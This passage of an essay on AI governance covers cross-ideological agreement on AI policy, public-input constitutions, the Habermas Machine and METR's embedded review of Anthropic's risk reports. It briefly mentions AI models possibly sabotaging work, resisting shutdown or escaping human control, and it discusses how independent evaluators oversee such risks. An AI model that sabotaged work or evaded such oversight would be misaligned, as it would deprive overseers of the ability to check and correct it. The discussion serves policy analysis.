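The conflict between testing predictions and acting early may be easier to reduce. Wood fears that AI will weaken workers and governments, while many accelerationists expect it to raise wages. Without settling who is right, both sides could support a tax on computing power that a legislature passes now but that takes effect only if workers' share of national income falls by three percentage points within five years. An accelerationist who believes his own forecast would expect to lose nothing by agreeing, and Wood would get a reform in place while governments can still pass one. The two sides would still argue about how to measure the share, and a future legislature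 could repeal the tax before it applied.

### What people have agreed on so far

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This agreement may not be an overlapping consensus, because people can want slower progress out of worry about jobs, children or human extinction, and those worries call for different laws. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries that year found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than Europeans and North Americans, so an American majority is weak evidence of what the world would accept.

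Several coalitions have agreed on something more definite. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement was specific about the ban but vague about the conditions for lifting it, and it named nobody to decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

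The Institute's New Orleans meeting was also politically broad. Participants included staff from the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank), the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), along with clergy and bereaved parents. Their attendance does not show that they signed anything, and signatories had only to agree with the "spirit" of the draft's principles. Some of the principles were more exact than Wood's. These included criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and pre-release tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts.

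Technoprogressives would welcome most of that draft, including shared prosperity and the warning against lock-in. But in the preamble, the Institute complains of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a description that could easily include anyone who favours genetic enhancement. Maritain's approach would avoid this problem by leaving the reasons out of the shared text. The two groups could then agree on an off-switch and liability for developers, and Bannon and the unions could still give their own reasons elsewhere.

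Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe a similar overlap between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and those who worry about losing control of AI. The two groups disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is, but they support many of the same policies, and both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Each group's reasons don't depend on the other's, as Rawls's theory requires.

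#### Experiments in finding common ground

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, tried to get rules for an AI system from the public. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. A program sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept statements that did well in both. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own.

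Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and language. But one of the groups had liked a statement about putting the needs of marginalised communities first, and the other had liked one about putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had dropped both for lack of agreement, so the method worked by leaving out the kind of question that divides socialists from libertarians.

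In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported experiments with a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher. In groups of about five, people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rate them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the machine revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after they used the machine.

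The mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better. The machine also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The 8-point rise is still encouraging, because members' own views had moved closer together. But nobody had to pay more tax or give up a profitable product as a result. A citizen who accepts a paragraph about AI risk has conceded much less than a company that cancels a model.

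Later work has run into the same limits. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its existing rules, and OpenAI changed some of the others in response but kept the final decision. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of values should stay visible while people deliberate, rather than be smoothed over. A statement that every group rates highly may be fair or just too bland to object to. Publishing the rejected statements alongside it would help readers tell which.

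Signing a statement commits people to little, for much the same reason. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed. None of the leading companies paused. The organisers had a clear text and broad support, but they could not bind anyone who refused.

### Conventions instead of convergence

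Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think looking for shared values is the wrong place to start. They argue that much work on AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree on a single ethics. They doubt this because deep disagreements persist among educated people who have had plenty of time to argue. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a patchwork quilt, with conventions and institutions as the stitches.

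On this view, people can live together without agreeing on principles, even principles they would each accept for different reasons. Somebody who loses a court case may obey the ruling because they accept the court's authority, because the police would make them, because they benefit from the system overall, or from habit. Leibo and colleagues want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms, and want several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, to share the decisions. A rude joke might be acceptable from an AI that helps comedians but not from one that answers customers' complaints.

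They also point out that even a neutral-sounding goal, like preventing human extinction, stops being neutral once someone acts on it. People have to decide what to sacrifice for it, who will bear the losses and which aspects of human life to preserve, and some cultures rank sacred values above survival. A joint effort may never start if everyone waits for the others, and once it starts, each member is tempted to leave the burden to the rest.

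Wood is not really their target, since he doesn't expect people to converge on one ethics and, like them, wants many institutions and a variety of approaches. Unlike them, he begins with a list of principles and hopes that institutions will follow. The history supports Leibo and colleagues here. The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on percentages, money and trade restrictions without ever agreeing on an environmental philosophy.

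Their approach also has weaknesses. People keep to an arrangement out of habit, self-interest and fear of the police only while the balance of power lasts, and a company or country with a decisive lead in AI might upset that balance. They recognise that one group gaining overwhelming power is the main danger and rely on monitoring and sanctions to prevent it. But inspectors and legislators have to want to impose those sanctions even when it would be more profitable not to, so at least some people need to be committed to a principle.

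They also decline to separate facts from opinions, and treat standards of evidence as customs that vary between cultures. That makes sense for deciding which jokes are offensive, but whether an AI system will resist being switched off does not depend on anyone's customs, and a community that got the answer wrong could endanger all the others.

### The spiral of trust

Wood proposes that people who distrust one another start by building an institution or a tool that deserves a limited amount of trust. If it does well, they use it to scrutinise more powerful systems, and they trust it with more only when its record justifies that. He calls this process a spiral of trust. The trust should be "warranted, bounded, contestable, and revisable", so it must shrink when the record gets worse. He judges a record more by how quickly people find, admit and correct their mistakes than by whether they make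 any.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, are a good test of the idea, although there is no sign that either took it from Wood. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic showed METR drafts, including unredacted ones, and answered questions. In May, after reviewing a later report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews and expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report to match.

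*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the report's reasoning but had little chance to discover what it had left out.

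The terms changed on 15 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and desks, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic's reason was that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

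The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The second finding was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, so its publication is better evidence of METR's freedom than favorable reviews would be.

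The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

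Anthropic now trusts METR with far more of its secrets. The public's trust has had less to build on. People outside Anthropic have more reason than before to think that METR knows what it is talking about, but they still have to take much of its reasoning on faith.

A short record also proves little. A company that would suppress one damaging report in four would still have a 32% chance of publishing four damaging reports in a row, and a 6% chance of publishing ten. Harmless reports don't count, because no company has a reason to suppress them. A company that planned to stop cooperating only when the stakes became very high would have a perfect record until then.

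In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the new access began, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is misleading, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But "no" is too strong, because METR can tell legislators, customers and Anthropic's own employees things they would not otherwise have known, even though it cannot stop a model.

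Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper objection that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can audit a company because there are settled rules for what its accounts should show, but an AI evaluator has to rely on judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. She had warned against redactions like those made in November.

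Anthropic also reasonably worries that publishing everything would help its competitors. It could instead show the same unredacted evidence to a second group of evaluators, who would write their conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two groups agreed, outsiders would have more reason to believe them, provided the evaluators did not share friends and assumptions. If they disagreed, outsiders would at least know that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so it already has candidates for the second group.

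Anthropic could still end the arrangement, and it would have the strongest motive to do so just after an evaluator had found something serious. Only a law could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw.
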